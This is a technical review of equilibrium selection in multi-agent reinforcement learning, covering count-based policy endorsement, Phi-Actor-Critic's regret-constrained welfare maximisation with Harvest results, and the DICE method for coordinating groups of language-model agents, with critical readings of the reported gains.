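The agents need little communication. Three agents exchange six bits per phase, counting each recipient separately, or six million bits over a million phases. The main burden is the number of steps, because the agents draw their policies blindly. The number of exploration phases in the theorem grows with the square of the number of joint policies, and with ten states instead of three, the same three agents would have about 200 trillion joint policies.

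The theorem also assumes that one equilibrium is strictly the best and that ξ is small enough for that equilibrium's count to exceed all the others combined. Without such a majority, the agents' separate counts can lead them to a pair that is not an equilibrium. Suppose two agents endorse (x, a) 30 times, (x, b) 30 times and (y, c) 40 times. Agent 1's highest count is for x and agent 2's is for c, but (x, c) may not be an equilibrium. Kiremitci and colleagues note that agents who can see one another's actions could avoid this by counting joint policies.

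In the experiment that maximised total value, ξ was about 0.79. The theorem's condition would then require the best joint policy to lead the next best by about 43, when the highest conceivable total was 150. The method came close to the optimum anyway, so the condition is probably much stricter than necessary. But it can't be dropped lightly, because a very small ξ makes agents say "content" so rarely that learning stalls.

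Over T steps, the welfare lost relative to the best equilibrium is at most the sum of a constant, a term that grows like log T, and a term proportional to εT, where ε is the rate of random actions during exploration. The εT term arises because each agent evaluates its policy against opponents who sometimes act at random, so the agents may commit to a policy that is best only against such opponents. A lower ε reduces the loss but makes it harder to learn the value of untried actions.

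The method selects deterministic Nash equilibria, so it can't reach the correlated equilibrium of Chicken that gives the players a total of 10.5. The keep-or-send game has no deterministic stationary equilibrium, so the agents would never all be content unless they could stay content while passing up some gain from switching. With a tolerance of 1.2 for such gains, they could all be content with player 1 sending and player 2 keeping, since player 2 could gain only about 1.1 by switching.

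The agents must also report honestly. In Battle of the Sexes, player 2 could say "discontent" whenever the outcome is (A, A), and the counts would then favour (B, B). Kiremitci and colleagues point out that an agent can gain influence more subtly by using a smaller ξ than the others, which gives its own value more weight in the total. If it uses 0.01 while the others use 0.1, its value counts double.

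### Welfare under a limit on regret

Counting whole policies is infeasible in games whose states are images. *Phi-Actor-Critic* (Lee, Lelli and colleagues, 2026) uses neural networks instead and treats the choice of equilibrium as a constrained optimisation problem. The agents maximise the sum of their Q-values, subject to a limit on each agent's regret at not having swapped its action for another. The limit was 0.15 in the experiments. If an agent's regret exceeds it, the penalty on that regret rises, so training puts more weight on reducing it. CNRQ controls costs with penalties in the same way.

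The agents train together and share a central critic, a network that takes the whole state and everyone's actions as input. For each agent, the critic estimates the Q-value of the joint action and the gain from every alternative action in one calculation, without replaying the game with different actions. Each agent's network, called an actor, chooses actions based on what that agent can see, giving extra probability to actions it has positive regret for not taking. The regret limit is off early in training because regret can't be estimated for actions whose results the agents have never seen.

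After training, the actors need neither the critic nor a common random draw, which is convenient but gives up correlation. In a one-shot game, any CE that players reach by randomising independently is also a Nash equilibrium. Lee and colleagues' version of Chicken pays each player 3 if both yield and 0 if neither does. If only one yields, that player gets 1 and the other gets 4. The only Nash equilibrium that treats the players equally gives each an expected payoff of 2, while a referee who randomises evenly over the three outcomes in which somebody yields could give each 8/3.

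In the Stag Hunt, the trained agents hunted stag, while the comparison methods tended to settle on hare. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the trained agents learned to cooperate, which Lee and colleagues present as a success. Cooperation gives a better outcome, but it isn't a CE of the one-shot game, because in their version a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 instead of 3. That regret of 2 is far above the limit of 0.15. Repeating the game for 25 rounds doesn't make cooperation an equilibrium if the players know when it ends, because the one-shot game has only one equilibrium. Benoît and Krishna's theorem requires several equilibria for the same reason.

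The largest test was Harvest, in which agents collect apples that grow back faster when other apples are nearby. If everyone picks greedily, the apples run out. Lee and colleagues compared their method with MAPPO, a standard method that also shares a central critic among agents during training but doesn't track regret, and with QMIX, which combines the agents' separate values into one team value. The Gini coefficient in the table is 0 when all agents earn the same and approaches 1 as one agent takes everything.

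| Method | Total reward | Gini coefficient | Total reward × (1 − Gini) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-Actor-Critic | 134.33 ± 3.46 | 0.26 | 99.41 ± 2.67 |
| MAPPO | 116.55 ± 7.96 | 0.18 | 95.48 ± 7.60 |
| QMIX | 94.49 ± 25.08 | 0.40 | 59.27 ± 18.27 |

The agents earned about 15% more than MAPPO's agents but shared the reward less equally. On the combined measure in the last column, the difference between the two methods is smaller than the variation between MAPPO's five runs.

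The ranking of methods in smaller games also depends on whether one values high reward or low regret. In a game where agents must spread out to cover landmarks, Phi-Actor-Critic had the highest reward, −42.24, against −53.55 for the next best method. The method with the lowest regret had the worst reward, −91.24, so low regret alone doesn't lead to a good outcome. In a chase game, MAPPO earned 227.69 and Phi-Actor-Critic only 12.55, but MAPPO's agents had about twice as much regret, distributed about forty times more unevenly. Lee and colleagues count this as a win for their method because its agents had less reason to deviate, but such a low reward is strange for an algorithm that maximises welfare.

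The critic estimates the regrets. These estimates cover only deviations at a single step, and the running average gives more weight to recent play, whereas the theorems about correlated equilibrium use a plain average over the whole history. The method also requires a short list of actions, so it doesn't yet apply to continuous controls.

### Groups of language-model agents

The same problem occurs when several language models work on a task together. One agent may split the problem into parts while another expects the group to debate complete solutions. Either convention works if everyone follows it, but mixing them doesn't. In *DICE*, Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue that such mismatches are a main reason why groups of models often fail to beat a single strong model that makes several attempts.

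Xie and colleagues proved that if learners keep choosing the worse equilibrium, the welfare loss grows linearly with the number of rounds. If two equilibria have total payoffs that differ by Δ, and the learners choose the worse one with probability at least p in every round from k₀ on, they lose at least pΔ per round on average. The expected loss after T rounds is therefore at least pΔ(T − k₀ + 1). In the Stag Hunt, Δ is 8 − 6 = 2, so players who hunt hare together 10% of the time lose at least 0.2 per round, or 2,000 over 10,000 rounds. The proof assumes that the learners keep choosing badly, so it gives a lower bound on the loss but doesn't show how often this failure happens.

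Their remedy is to add entropy to each agent's own objective. This changes the agents' incentives, whereas the maximum-entropy rule picks one of the game's exact equilibria. An agent with temperature α plays each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/α), so it favours better actions without always choosing the best. When every agent responds to the others in this way, their joint policy is a quantal response equilibrium. It isn't a CE of the original game, since an agent could usually gain by always choosing its best action.

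There is only one such equilibrium at a high enough temperature. Xie and colleagues show this in a game where two players get 1 each if both choose L, 0.7 each if both choose R, and nothing otherwise; the threshold there is about 0.261. The last two columns describe the equilibrium that favours L.

| Temperature | Number of equilibria | Probability of L | Payoff to each player |
|---|---|---|---|
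| 0.1 | 3 | almost 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.27 | 1 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| 0.425 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.56 | 0.45 |

The general theory guarantees a unique equilibrium only above 0.425, and at that temperature the players have already lost a quarter of the payoff.

A unique equilibrium also isn't necessarily a good one. In this game, L is both the better choice and the safer one. In the Stag Hunt, stag is the better choice but hare is the safer one. Above a temperature of about 0.28, the equilibrium in which players mostly hunt stag disappears and only the one in which they hunt hare remains, as with random mistakes. Xie and colleagues prove that the total welfare loss stays bounded however long the agents learn, but they measure the loss against the unique equilibrium, not the best one.

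### What DICE achieved

In DICE, a coordinator sends a message of at most 70 tokens (word fragments) to three other models, which answer without seeing one another's work. The coordinator then combines the answers, and the result becomes public. The DICE-PC version leaves the language models unchanged and learns only settings such as how randomly each model picks its words, while DICE-FT retrains part of each model. The agents always share the public record, and during training they also share a central network that combines their value estimates.

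Xie and colleagues report average gains of 4.3 percentage points for DICE-PC and 8.5 points for DICE-FT on six benchmarks of reasoning and planning. The two figures have different baselines, and DICE-PC actually scored higher than DICE-FT on all six. The 4.3 points also include the benefit of making eight attempts and keeping the best. A comparison with other systems separates the effects:

| System | One attempt | Several attempts, best one kept |
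|---|---|---|
| Single model | 76.4 | 77.9 |
| Three agents with fixed settings | 78.5 | 79.4 |
| DICE-PC | 79.8 | 81.2 |

The learned coordination therefore added 1.3 points with one attempt and 1.8 with several, but much of the headline figure comes from having more agents and more attempts.

The evidence for the mechanism is better in a text version of Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own. Two copies of a small language model scored 18.7 on average with the entropy terms, 14.3 without them and 15.8 when they debated instead. A moderate temperature worked best, as the score fell to 16.1 at a quarter of the default temperature and 15.4 at four times the default.

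It is less clear that the agents had a unique equilibrium. Uniqueness requires the lowest temperature to exceed a number that measures how strongly the agents' choices affect one another. Xie and colleagues estimated this number only in Hanabi, because the larger benchmarks would need too much computation. They report that the lowest temperature exceeded it by 0.074. But the lower of their two default temperatures is 0.01, so either the estimate was negative or the Hanabi experiments used different temperatures. The paper's simpler sufficient condition cannot be met in practice, since it requires a temperature above 10,100 for two agents with rewards of at most 1 and a discount factor of 0.99.

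The coordinator's message mattered almost as much as the entropy. When Xie and colleagues removed the coordinator and let the agents combine their answers directly, the Hanabi score fell to 15.2. The 70-token message works like a public signal of which convention every agent should follow. Allowing up to 100 tokens raised the score only to 18.9.
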